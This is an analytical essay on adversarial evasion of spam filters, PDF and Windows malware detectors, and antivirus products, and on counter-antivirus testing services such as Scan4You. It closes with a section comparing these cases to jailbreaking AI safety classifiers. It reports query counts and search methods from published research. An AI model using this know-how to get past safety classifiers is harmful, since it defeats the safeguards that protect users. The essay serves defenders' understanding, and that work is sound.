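Against naive Bayes, this search took an average of 3,083 queries, and 59 of the words it found would get half of the blocked spam through. Against maximum entropy, it took 4,262 queries, and 20 words were enough. A slower search that ranked the words by weight reduced the number needed to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but took more than 60,000 queries. Against naive Bayes, then, about 3,000 queries roughly halved the number of words that the best guess needed, and the next 59,000 halved it again.

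The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than the other filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but the attacker needed only about a third as many words to beat it. It gave very large weights to a few words, and a search with feedback finds those words. When the researchers trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries.

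Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on what the attacker gets for them. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. They didn't count flags against the attacker. In more than 60% of runs, the quicker search found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries. Each good word accounts for one allowed message, so up to 900 of those queries could have been flagged. At a limit of 50 flags per account, that would use up 18 accounts.

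Files are harder to alter than emails. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, attacked two detectors of malicious PDF documents and saw only whether the detector accepted or rejected each file. PDFrate applies 1,000 decision trees to a document's contents and metadata, and its score is the share of trees that classify the document as malicious. Hidost classifies a file by which kinds of object appear where in its structure. The attacker used a tool to make random edits to 500 malicious files and opened each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that recorded whether the file still tried to contact the attacker's servers.

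A long enough chain of random edits eventually gets a malware file past the detector, but it also eventually breaks the malware. The attacker needs to get past the detector before the malware breaks. Dang and colleagues counted how many edits it took to reach each point along several chains, effectively turning yes-or-no answers into a score. They then continued from the chains that evaded the detector soonest relative to when the malware broke.

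All 500 files got past both detectors and still worked. Most needed no more than 494 queries against PDFrate, and the hardest needed up to 786. Against Hidost, each file needed at least 427 queries. Not every query would have been flagged, because the attacker has to submit some files that the detector accepts to find where it stops flagging them.

The researchers also ran a search that learned nothing from a block. It made a fresh chain of edits, submitted the last version that still worked, and started again if the detector rejected it. This search also succeeded on every file, but it needed more than 1,000 chains on average against PDFrate and about 1,550 against Hidost. Learning from the detector's answers typically cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four, a much smaller reduction than the toy examples with independent switches or scales would suggest.

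Part of the saving came from the sandbox, which gave the attacker a second source of feedback that the detector's operator couldn't see or limit. Attackers of commercial chatbots usually lack this second source. When an input classifier blocks a disguised request, the attacker doesn't find out whether the model would have understood it, unless they can try it on a similar model without a filter.

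### Attackers who saw a score

A year earlier, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked PDFrate and Hidost with the same 500 files while seeing the detectors' scores. Their genetic programming search made 48 randomly edited copies of a file, discarded those that no longer worked in the sandbox, kept the ones with the best scores, and edited those again for up to 20 generations, so one run tested up to about 960 versions of a file. When a run failed, they rebuilt the starting population using edits that had worked on other files. Every file had evaded PDFrate by the fourth round of runs and Hidost by the second. On one desktop computer, the attack took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 against Hidost, nearly all of it spent waiting for the sandbox.

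Some edits could be reused on many files. One edit got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, and one sequence of 61 edits got 334 past Hidost. These are the malware equivalent of a universal jailbreak. The sample exaggerates how common they are, because all 500 files exploited one of two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader. The researchers had started with 10,980 malicious files and kept those that showed malicious behavior in their sandbox, still worked after repackaging, and were caught by both detectors. Hidost had missed 882 of the 1,384 working files before any edits.

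Evasions of one detector sometimes worked on the other. For 388 of the files, a version made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, without any queries to PDFrate. Only two files had a version made to evade PDFrate that also evaded Hidost. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that changing a file's structure enough to evade Hidost also alters the features that PDFrate counts, while changes that leave the structure alone can be enough to evade PDFrate.

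Hidost's designers had tested it against what they regarded as the strongest conceivable imitation attack, and missed files rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack could only add content to a file, but this restriction doesn't fully explain why Xu and colleagues' attack worked better, since 761 of the 2,859 evasive files they made against Hidost had only gained features. Both detectors relied on malware authors not bothering to do things like fill a document with ordinary text, which they can easily do once they have a reason.

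The 100% figure for Hidost needs a correction. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) reported a bug that made the attack software evaluate the wrong features. With the bug fixed, their copy of the same version of Hidost resisted the attack on 16% of 100 test files, while a newer version and a copy of PDFrate each resisted it on only 2%. When the researchers reduced each of PDFrate's features to present or absent, so that adding more of something already in a file made no difference, the attack failed on all 100 files, and accuracy on ordinary files stayed above 99.9% by a standard measure.

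Xu and colleagues had suggested that hiding the scores might make their attack infeasible, but Dang and colleagues showed that this wouldn't have protected these detectors. They also compared the yes-or-no search directly with the score-based search, allowing each 2,500 queries per file. For this test they made the detectors stricter by lowering the score at which a file counts as malicious. With PDFrate's threshold at 0.35 instead of 0.5, the yes-or-no search got 35% of the files through and the score-based search got 26%. Against a stricter Hidost, the figures were 62% and 50%.

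This comparison does not show that a score is less useful to an attacker than a yes or no, because the two searches used different methods, and only the yes-or-no search measured how close each file was to breaking. Dang and colleagues also switched off the reuse of successful edits, which had helped the score-based search the most. Measuring the value of a score would require running the same search with and without it.

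At the stricter thresholds, the search that learned nothing from blocks got only 5% of files past PDFrate and 8% past Hidost, so feedback helped much more once the detector was harder to beat. A fairly small change in threshold also cut the yes-or-no attacker's success from 100% to 35%. PDFrate's designers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected accuracy, because most files score close to 0 or 1. A detector like that can add a margin of safety with little loss of accuracy, but a safety classifier with many harmless queries near its threshold would produce more false positives if it added the same margin.

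### Windows programs and commercial antivirus

Later studies mostly test attacks on detectors of malicious Windows programs, often EMBER, a public benchmark released in 2018. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews the main attack tools. Most of them learn by trial and error which edits to make to a file. An early tool, Gym-malware, got between 10% and 24% of its test files past a classifier, only about two percentage points better than random edits. A recent one, MalwareTotal, got 98.67% past EMBER.

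A strategy learned from one detector often doesn't work on others. A tool called AMG got 53.84% of files past EMBER, but the same strategy got only 2.31% past commercial antivirus products on average, while random edits got 11.65% past them. AMG had used the feedback to learn weaknesses particular to EMBER.

Commercial malware detectors are vulnerable to tools that attack them directly. MalwareTotal got 92.63% and 98.52% of files past two highly rated products, while an older tool, GAMMA, got 17.33% and 14.93% past them. Testing the first product only with GAMMA would have suggested that it stops about five in six attacks. A low success rate in a laboratory may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong filter.

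Košťál and Jureček ran five such tools on a large collection of real malware and published the results as a dataset. EMBER missed 98.35% of the 44,347 altered files in the first part of the dataset and 92.20% of the 33,596 in the second. Not all of these misses were due to the attack, because EMBER had already missed 57.9% of the source files in the first part and 26.6% in the second before they were altered.

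Researchers made all of these files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, instead collected evasive malware that other people had made. They used VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, to find 6,315 files that none of the products flagged at first but at least five unrelated ones flagged in a scan a month or more later. They then tested a newly trained classifier on these files. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.997 on ordinary malware and 0.57 on the evasive files.

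Part of that drop occurred because malware made up half the files in the ordinary test but only 2% in the evasive one. When malware is rare, the same false-positive rate produces many more false alarms for each detection. A fairer comparison is with a test in which the researchers mixed the same 303,000 harmless files with 2,709 files from malware families that weren't in the training data. The classifier scored 0.90 on that test, so the evasive files were considerably harder to detect than malware that was merely new.

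The classifier also did well on ordinary files from the 12 weeks after its training data ended, which suggests that a few months of drift did little damage. Nobody knows how the makers of the 6,315 files got them past 70 products. They may have tested the files against antivirus software first, or some files may have evaded detection by chance, given the very large number that people upload. The dataset shows that a newly trained classifier has trouble with these files, but not how many queries, if any, their makers used.

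The table puts the experiments side by side. "Before" means before anyone altered the samples.

| Study | Classifier | Feedback | Queries | Detection before and after | Did altered samples work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Cumming, first attack | POPFile | None | None | Spam blocked before; 99.96% blocked after | Original message kept |
| Graham-Cumming, second attack | POPFile, one user | Whether a message arrived | 10,000 | Spam blocked before; a small word set gets it through | Original message kept |
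| Lowd and Meek, guessing | Naive Bayes; maximum entropy | None | None | Half of blocked spam passes with 112 or 149 words | Original message kept |
| Lowd and Meek, quick search | Same | Yes or no | 3,083; 4,262 | Half passes with 59 or 20 words | Original message kept |
| Lowd and Meek, slow search | Same | Yes or no | 61,982; 68,987 | Half passes with 29 or 9 words | Original message kept |
| Dang and colleagues | PDFrate; Hidost | Yes or no | Mostly up to 494 for PDFrate; from 427 for Hidost | 100% before, 0% after | Yes, in a sandbox |
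| Xu and colleagues | PDFrate; Hidost | Score | Up to about 960 per run | 100% before, 0% after | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Tong and colleagues, bug fixed | PDFrate; two versions of Hidost | Score | Up to about 960 per run | 2% to 16% after | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER | Mostly yes or no | Varies by tool | 42.1% before, 1.65% after; 73.4% before, 7.8% after | Tools designed to keep files working |
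| Joyce and colleagues | New classifier | Unknown | Unknown | Score of 0.997 on ordinary malware, 0.57 on evasive files | Real malware |

In the query experiments, the filter did not change during the search and nobody closed the attacker's account. Xu and colleagues state this as an assumption, and note that it holds if the attacker has a copy of the detector. Dang and colleagues open with the example of an email provider that blacklists senders after a limited number of tests, but the only limit in their experiments was 2,500 queries per file against the stricter detectors. The query counts therefore estimate how many queries a search needs when the operator does nothing. They also come from small samples of a few file types, and from searches that counted as successful once any version got through.

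### Whether retraining restored detection

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining the filters on the messages that beat them. They first added words from their lists to spam until each message got through, giving up after 100 words. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the quick search and 87% less when they came from the slow one. The maximum-entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 additional messages, including the altered spam, and counted these messages several times so that the 500,000 older ones wouldn't outweigh them. Afterwards, both filters blocked within 1.4% of the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack, whether or not the spam contained the added words.

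The test covered one round, and the spammer reused the old word list instead of searching for new words. Lowd and Meek called it preliminary, and wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could search.

Tong and colleagues let the attacker search again after each repair. They ran Xu and colleagues' attack on 40 malicious PDFs, added the resulting files to the training data, retrained the detector, and attacked the new version, repeating this for ten rounds. In the first few rounds, each new search still found many more evasions. The attack began to fail noticeably against the older version of Hidost only after six rounds. By the end, that version resisted the attack on 96% of 100 files it hadn't trained on, up from 16%, and the newer version resisted on 98%, up from 2%. Detection of ordinary malware hardly changed, and running the attack for more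 generations made little difference.

Ten rounds of retraining closed off one method of attack, but the detectors were much weaker against attacks they had not trained on. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose what to add to a file. It needs to know which features the detector uses, but otherwise receives only yes-or-no answers. In most cases it got every sample past the retrained detectors. This result is less realistic than the others because MalGAN altered lists of features, not actual PDFs. But the researchers also tried 376 working files that an earlier team had made, without any knowledge of the detectors, by hiding malicious code in harmless documents. These evaded most of the retrained detectors too.

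Detectors held up better when they were trained against a simulated attacker who could change anything except the features that malware needs to work. For the older Hidost, Tong and colleagues found only eight of these among about 6,000 features. A detector that used only those eight gave too many false alarms, but one that kept all its features and trained against the simulated attacker resisted Xu and colleagues' attack on 87% of files, and the newer Hidost resisted it on 100%. Both also caught every MalGAN sample. The researchers suggest that a link or an attachment might play the same role in spam. The approach requires defenders to know what the attacker can't do without, which is easier for a program that has to run than for a request that someone can word however they like.

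None of these experiments measured how many days a classifier stays effective. Tong and colleagues counted rounds, and the length of a round outside the laboratory depends on how quickly the attacker searches and how quickly the operator notices.

Frequent retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, labelled "harmless", to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Correctly labelled junk did far less damage when Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 one-word spams to a spam filter that retrained itself on every message. The filter correctly classified them all as spam, and retraining on them lowered its detection rate from 99.80% to just under 97%. An operator who retrains on evasions therefore has to find them and label them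 correctly first, and cannot rely on the filter's own labels because evasions are the samples it got wrong.

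## How long deployed spam filters lasted

Researchers measure laboratory attacks in queries or rounds of retraining, but the history of email filtering shows how long filters lasted in calendar time. Since about 2002, email providers have run filters against people who earn money by getting past them. Individual rules often lost much of their value within a year or two. Filtering as a whole remained effective because providers kept replacing the rules and began judging messages by sender as well as content.

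### What became of the statistical filter

Many early filters looked for suspicious words, and eWeek reported that spammers evaded them by misspelling the words or putting punctuation inside them. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) proposed a filter that would learn from examples which words to look for. His program, a version of naive Bayes, was trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It classified each new message using the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way.

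Graham reported that his Bayesian filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. By comparison, a rule that blocked every message containing the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) dates the first papers on Bayesian spam filtering to 1998, but Graham told Haskins in an interview that the earlier filters hadn't worked very well.

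These figures came from Graham's own mail. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp, so a message containing the word "Lisp" was very likely to pass his filter. He thought every user should have a filter trained on their own mail, partly because a spammer who tuned a message against a general filter wouldn't know which words would help it past each recipient's filter. Graham-Cumming's experiment supports him, since it took 10,000 messages to find such words for a single user. A filter shared by all the customers of a webmail service offers less protection, since a spammer can open an account there and see which messages arrive.

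Graham also expected filters to keep up when spammers disguised their words, and he was largely right, because a misspelling that never occurs in legitimate mail is stronger evidence of spam than the correctly spelled word. His prediction that spammers would run out of ways to phrase a sales pitch held up less well, because by 2006 they were sending the pitch as a picture, which text-only filters couldn't read. Zeller (2006), in *The Fight Against V1 at gra (and Other Spam)*, noted that the pictures made messages much larger, so spammers used more bandwidth to send fewer of them.

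His boldest prediction was that good filters would make spam unprofitable and spammers would stop sending it. Instead, spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, though most users saw little of it. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and concluded that the spam business was still alive despite a fall in volume. An introduction to an excerpt from Brunton's *Spam* describes the scientists as fighting "a constantly losing battle". That is a fair description of their efforts to reduce the amount of spam sent, but filters did much better at keeping it out of inboxes.

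### How long particular rules kept working

The best evidence on individual rules comes from SpamAssassin, a free filter that checks each message against several hundred rules. Each matching rule adds points, and the filter normally flags a message that reaches five. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran 495 of these rules on about three years of spam, averaging 38,889 messages a month, to measure which tricks spammers stopped using.

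*Spam Construction Trends*, in which Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study, reports that 48% of the tricks in the original study went extinct, meaning that their use fell to zero or nearly zero. Another 13% stayed in use to the end even though the filter could detect them, and the other 39% had mixed or erratic histories. In Irwin and Friedman's own collection of 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, 51% of the tricks went extinct, 31% persisted and 18% had mixed histories. They had to write their own definitions because Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs, and they counted a trick as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared. Their 51% therefore probably overstates how many working filter rules stopped being useful.

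Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, tested old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages collected between 1998 and 2010 by spam traps, which are addresses set up only to attract spam. They switched off rules that consult outside blocklists because they couldn't recover the old lists.

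The new rules in each release matched fewer features per message after the release date, except in the 2009 release, which spammers had barely had time to react to. Most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release matched more rules than the other five releases on over 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but on less than 30% of that sent in 2007. It may still have blocked many of the messages on which another release matched more rules.

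The developers' decisions to add and remove rules give another estimate of how long rules lasted. The table uses Guerra and colleagues' counts of additions and removals in each release.

| Release | Rules | Months since previous release | Share of previous release's rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| July 2003 | 591 | 9 | 47% |
| June 2004 | 463 | 11 | 47% |
| June 2005 | 500 | 12 | 74% |
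| January 2007 | 636 | 19 | 54% |
| June 2009 | 475 | 29 | 60% |

The developers removed rules more slowly as time went on. At the initial rate, they would have removed half the rules in about 8 months, and at the final rate, in about 40 months. A steady rate over the whole period would have removed half every 19 months. These figures only roughly indicate how long a rule could catch spam, because developers may also drop a rule when it causes false positives or when a better one replaces it.

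Filtering techniques could fail much faster at large providers. At Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, spammers adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on a broad range of past mail. Hotmail was a large target, and anyone could open a test account there. Guerra and colleagues' yearly averages would not show such quick reactions.

Other evidence suggests that spam changed slowly. Guerra and colleagues summarise a 2004 analysis by Sullivan, who applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 messages and found that features that stayed constant carried 70% of the information, while changing ones carried 16%. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project covering two years, found that the filter's effectiveness hardly changed as spam and the filter both evolved. This is consistent with individual rules becoming less effective, because the developers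 were updating the filter throughout.

### Which tricks survived detection

Subject lines in capitals appeared in 13% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule against them and in 1% afterwards. The share of spam with a string of zeroes in the message identifier fell from 15% to almost none. But the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after the filter began to detect them.

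Guerra and colleagues list ten persistent tricks, five of which appear, from the rules' names, to concern how a sending computer identifies itself when it connects. The ten extinct tricks mostly concern wording, formatting or badly forged headers. It is easier for a spammer to fix a subject line by editing a template than to hide that the mail comes from a hijacked home computer.

Some spammers kept using the same style of message for years after filters could detect it. One large group of messages became common around 2004. The first four filter releases caught at most 22% of it, but the 2007 release caught nearly all of it. These messages still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old software or still believed that their methods worked.

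It is also hard to show that a rule caused a trick to disappear. Pu and Webb credited better detection for the decline of a family of tricks that used HTML to break up suspicious words. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin added rules against these tricks in 2004 and took this as support. But the decline began at the end of 2003, so those rules can't have started it, although other filters might have. At Hotmail, one such trick fell from 5% of spam in 2003 to nothing in 2004, soon after Microsoft began detecting it. A related trick with many more variants rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

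### From the message to the sender

Spammers could easily rewrite a message, so defenders looked for something harder to change. In a 2006 news release from Georgia Tech, the computer scientist Nick Feamster said that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" and suggested looking at where on the network spam came from. Before reading a message, a receiving server can check the connecting computer's address against a blocklist, a shared list of known spam sources. A provider can also track sender reputation, its own record of how much mail from each address or domain its users have reported.

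In slides from about that time, Feamster reported that about 95% of the hijacked computers he studied were on at least one blocklist. Some spammers instead had internet routers briefly direct traffic for a block of addresses to them, sent their mail and then withdrew the route. Blocklists included only about half of the addresses that sent spam this way.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011), a study of the spam business, describes how blocklists pushed spammers towards cheap webmail accounts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Criminals sold access to 1,000 hijacked computers in Western countries for about $200, and to the same number in Asia for $5 to $10. Most blocklists updated hourly, so a spammer with enough bandwidth could send tens of millions of messages from an address before it was blocked. A single address's reputation could therefore become useless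 even faster than a text rule, but the spammer had to keep acquiring new addresses.

Reputation also depends on knowing who sent a message, but email originally let senders put any address in the "From" line. Three authentication standards partly fix this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that the result matches the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

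A spammer can pass all these checks by registering a domain, and when Microsoft's early Sender ID scheme came out, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. Authentication makes it harder to spoof a bank's domain, and it lets a provider attach complaints to the right domain. But Levchenko and colleagues found that many domains cost less than $1 in bulk, so a domain's bad reputation does little to stop a spammer unless providers are also wary of domains with no history.

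In February 2024, Google began requiring bulk senders, those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep the rate of spam reports from users below 0.3%. Google later said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This shows that senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much spam the rules stopped, because plenty of unauthenticated mail is harmless and spammers can authenticate theirs.

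Google's figures for Gmail as a whole are also self-reported. In July 2015, the company said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. In October 2023, it said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. These figures don't show a trend, because the 0.1% is a share of inbox mail and the 99.9% is a share of attacks. A provider also can't count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognise. If the 2023 figures are accurate, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day still got through.

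### Why filtering held up while rules decayed

Spam filters lasted partly because they didn't depend on any single rule. Irwin and Friedman found that the average spam message matched about nine of SpamAssassin's tests. A spammer who avoided one test would still match about eight, and would often have to change several things at once to get under the spam threshold.

Constant retraining probably mattered more. Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 people had labelled by hand, and did not retrain it for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

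Retraining works well against spam because a message has to be sent to many people to be profitable. The more widely a spammer uses a wording that beats the filter, the faster the provider can learn to block it. If the spammer sends the message to a million inboxes and one recipient in 1,000 reports it, the provider gets 1,000 labelled copies of a message the filter missed.

Poor feedback to spammers explains less of the filters' success. At large webmail services, spammers could send test messages to their own accounts until one got through, then watch those accounts during the main mailing to see whether the filter had started blocking it. They could learn much less about personal filters, like the one Graham recommended. But services whose filters anyone could test also kept most spam out, so hiding the filter's decisions can't be the main reason spam filters worked. Spammers' test results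 did go out of date quickly, because the mailing itself produced new spam reports.

Thin profits are another possible explanation. In 2008, researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports that 347,590,389 messages advertising a pharmacy produced 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of the messages. In the researchers' test accounts, roughly one message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

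The researchers estimated that Storm's pharmacy spam brought in about $7,000 a day. According to SPAMfighter (2008), they concluded that low profit margins made spammers economically vulnerable to new defences. But their estimate covered one botnet over a few weeks, and they hadn't seen its owners' accounts.

Savage (2013) gives figures for affiliate programmes, the businesses that run online shops and pay spammers, known as affiliates, a commission. Direct costs took 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs such as commissions vary with sales and indirect costs stay fixed, sales could fall by 56% before the profit disappeared. About 10% of affiliates brought in roughly 80% of the revenue, so a defence that drove out only the less successful spammers would have left most of the business intact. Thin margins help explain why a filter can hurt spammers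 without stopping every message, but spam persisted despite them.

Payment systems looked like a better place to attack the spam business. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the shops they led to. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a server or a domain quickly and cheaply, but setting up an account with a new bank took days or weeks. Over the next four months, many programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

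Blocking payments can't explain why filters had worked until then, because Levchenko and colleagues were still proposing that American banks do it, and existing pressure on the banks hadn't stopped the trade. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that even closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed from this history, because providers were retraining filters, extending blocklists and adopting authentication over the same years and left no comparable group of users unprotected. Even a single rule may stop matching spam because spammers tested their messages and found the problem, copied a new template from someone else, or finished one campaign and started another. Data from spam traps can't distinguish between these explanations, because it contains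 the messages spammers sent but not the tests they ran first.

### Volume against a single success

A spammer needs many messages to get through, while someone seeking dangerous instructions from an AI model may need only one good answer. Suppose a provider improves its filter so that 0.1% of attempts get through instead of 1%. A spammer who sends the same number of messages loses 90% of their sales, which may be enough to ruin the business. But someone who needs only one success will probably still get it if they can make a few thousand independent attempts. A block rate like Gmail's 99.9% can keep most inboxes usable without stopping that kind of attacker.

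People who receive spam that a filter missed are annoyed and can report it, and these reports were the source of fresh labels that did most to keep spam filters working. AI companies lack this source because when a safety classifier misses a request for dangerous instructions, the person who receives the answer wanted it and has little reason to report it. The companies have to find these misses themselves or rely on researchers who report jailbreaks.

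Defenders may overlook rare attacks even when they could detect them. Guerra and colleagues concluded that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. This was sensible when harm was proportional to the number of messages, but a jailbreak that one person uses a few times would never reach that threshold. Such a jailbreak is more like targeted phishing, in which an attacker writes to one chosen victim, than bulk spam, and an average block rate across billions of messages is a poor measure of how well filters stop targeted phishing.

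Some differences favour the AI company. Someone with a complicated project may need dozens of reliable answers, and having to get past the filter repeatedly gives the company more chances to notice them. An email service has to accept mail from strangers using computers it doesn't control, whereas an AI company that runs its own model can require an account and record every query, including the blocked ones. Spammers also had to send their failed attempts to somebody's mail server, but they could spread them across thousands of hijacked machines and many providers.

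## How malware authors test against antivirus products

Spammers have to send test messages to somebody's mail server, but malware authors can test files on their own computers. Antivirus vendors sell their programs to anyone, and the programs run on the customer's machine. A malware author can install one on a spare computer, disconnect the computer from the internet and scan a new file. If the program detects the file, the author changes it and scans it again, without the vendor learning of either scan.

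An attacker who queries a company's server is much more exposed than one who tests against a private copy of the software. The company decides what to send back, records each query, and can retrain the filter or close the account before the attacker finds an input that gets through. An attacker with a private copy faces none of this, so Xu and colleagues' assumption of a fixed filter is close to the truth for installed antivirus software, at least until the next update. Flags to first success can be zero, because the first file the vendor could see has already passed the attacker's test.

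### Scan4You

Most malware authors need to test against several antivirus products because they don't know which one each victim will have. Public scanners such as VirusTotal check a file with dozens of products at once, but they share data from these scans with antivirus vendors, so a test can alert vendors to the malware. Counter-antivirus services offer the same kind of scan and promise not to share anything with vendors.

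Scan4You, which opened in 2009, became the largest known service of this kind. The antivirus vendor Trend Micro investigated it for five years. Scan4You charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.* reports that each scan checked a file against 30 products. A month's subscription would have covered about 200 searches of the length Dang and colleagues typically needed to get a file past PDFrate.

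Each product gave only a yes-or-no verdict, but the number of products that detected a file served as a rough score, so customers could see progress before the file was ready to use.

The most detailed public example of a Scan4You customer is the group that stole card data from an American retailer in November 2013. The court documents don't name the retailer, but The Daily Beast noted that the timing and description fit the breach at Target. The hackers submitted versions of their card-stealing program to Scan4You four times in two weeks, then deployed it on the weekend after Thanksgiving. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that they stole about 40 million card numbers and 70 million other personal records, and that the breach cost the retailer about $292 million.

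Four scans cost 60 cents at the single-scan price. The laboratory searches all needed far more than four queries, although the hackers may have run other tests that left no record at Scan4You. The hackers also started from a better position, because the laboratory attacks began with files that the detectors already caught, while the author of a new program may only need to confirm that nothing detects it yet.

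Other customers automated their testing. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to infect over 11 million computers, built Scan4You into the toolkit through an API so that its users could test their files without visiting the Scan4You website. Scan4You also sold its service through resellers in other countries, including reFUD.me, whose British owner went to prison for two years.

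American investigators had two of Scan4You's operators arrested in Latvia and extradited in 2017. Jurijs Martisevs, who handled advertising and technical support, pleaded guilty in March 2018. He agreed to a statement that the service had thousands of users and had scanned millions of malicious files. A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who designed and ran the service, after a five-day trial that May, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 years. The court found a loss of $20.5 billion. That figure reflects how seriously the court took the offence, but it is a poor estimate of the damage that testing added, because some of the malware would have worked without being tested.

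Private testing was cheap to provide and to buy, and Scan4You's operators made little by comparison. Trend Micro estimated the service's income at up to $15,000 a month in 2013, equivalent to 500 subscriptions, and thought it might later have doubled or tripled.

### Tests that the vendor could see

Scan4You's promise of secrecy was partly false, apparently by accident. Customers could check web addresses as well as files, to find out whether security products already blocked the sites their malware would use. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the operators had switched off the reports that the company's software normally sent back about scanned files. But the address checks relied on a database on Trend Micro's servers, so the company received every one.

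Trend Micro watched these checks from 2012 until the service closed. Malware authors usually checked an address just before starting a new campaign, and in many cases Trend Micro could block the address before they used it, so the result they had paid for was soon wrong. Two rival services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake, which let Trend Micro compare the sizes of the three.

Uploads to public scanners can warn vendors early in the same way. An author who tests an unfinished program there gives vendors a sample before the attack, and successive versions may show what the author is trying to fix. Vendors still have to pick those files out from everything else people upload, which may take time. Every product on VirusTotal at first missed the evasive files that Joyce and colleagues collected.

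Criminals clearly prefer to test malware where antivirus vendors can't see it. The security company eSentire reported that sellers of malware disguises favoured one counter-antivirus service because it didn't share samples with vendors. Sharing them would have led to more detections. Thousands of people used Scan4You even though public scanners covered many of the same products. But a scan cost only 15 cents, so their choice doesn't show how much it would have hurt them if vendors had seen their tests.

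When Scan4You closed in May 2017, Trend Micro expected its customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online. Address checks there did not grow significantly, so Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using public counter-antivirus services. The evidence is indirect, because the data would not have shown customers who scanned only files or who set up private scanners. Trend Micro suggests that some counter-antivirus services began as internal tools of criminal gangs, so some criminals had the skills to build a private scanner.

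Police were also pursuing customers of counter-antivirus services at the time, which may have deterred people from using them. Security Affairs' *European police target anti-malware detection services and their customers* describes a June 2017 operation in which officers in six European countries arrested six suspected users of a counter-antivirus platform and a related service, and interviewed 36 more.

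### AVCheck

On 27 May 2025, eight years after Scan4You closed, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized the domain of AVCheck, another of the largest services. AVCheck scanned files with 26 antivirus products and checked web and network addresses against 22 products and blocklists. The authorities also seized three domains belonging to sites that sold crypting, which means disguising malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators had made undercover purchases from the sites and linked email addresses and other data to ransomware groups.

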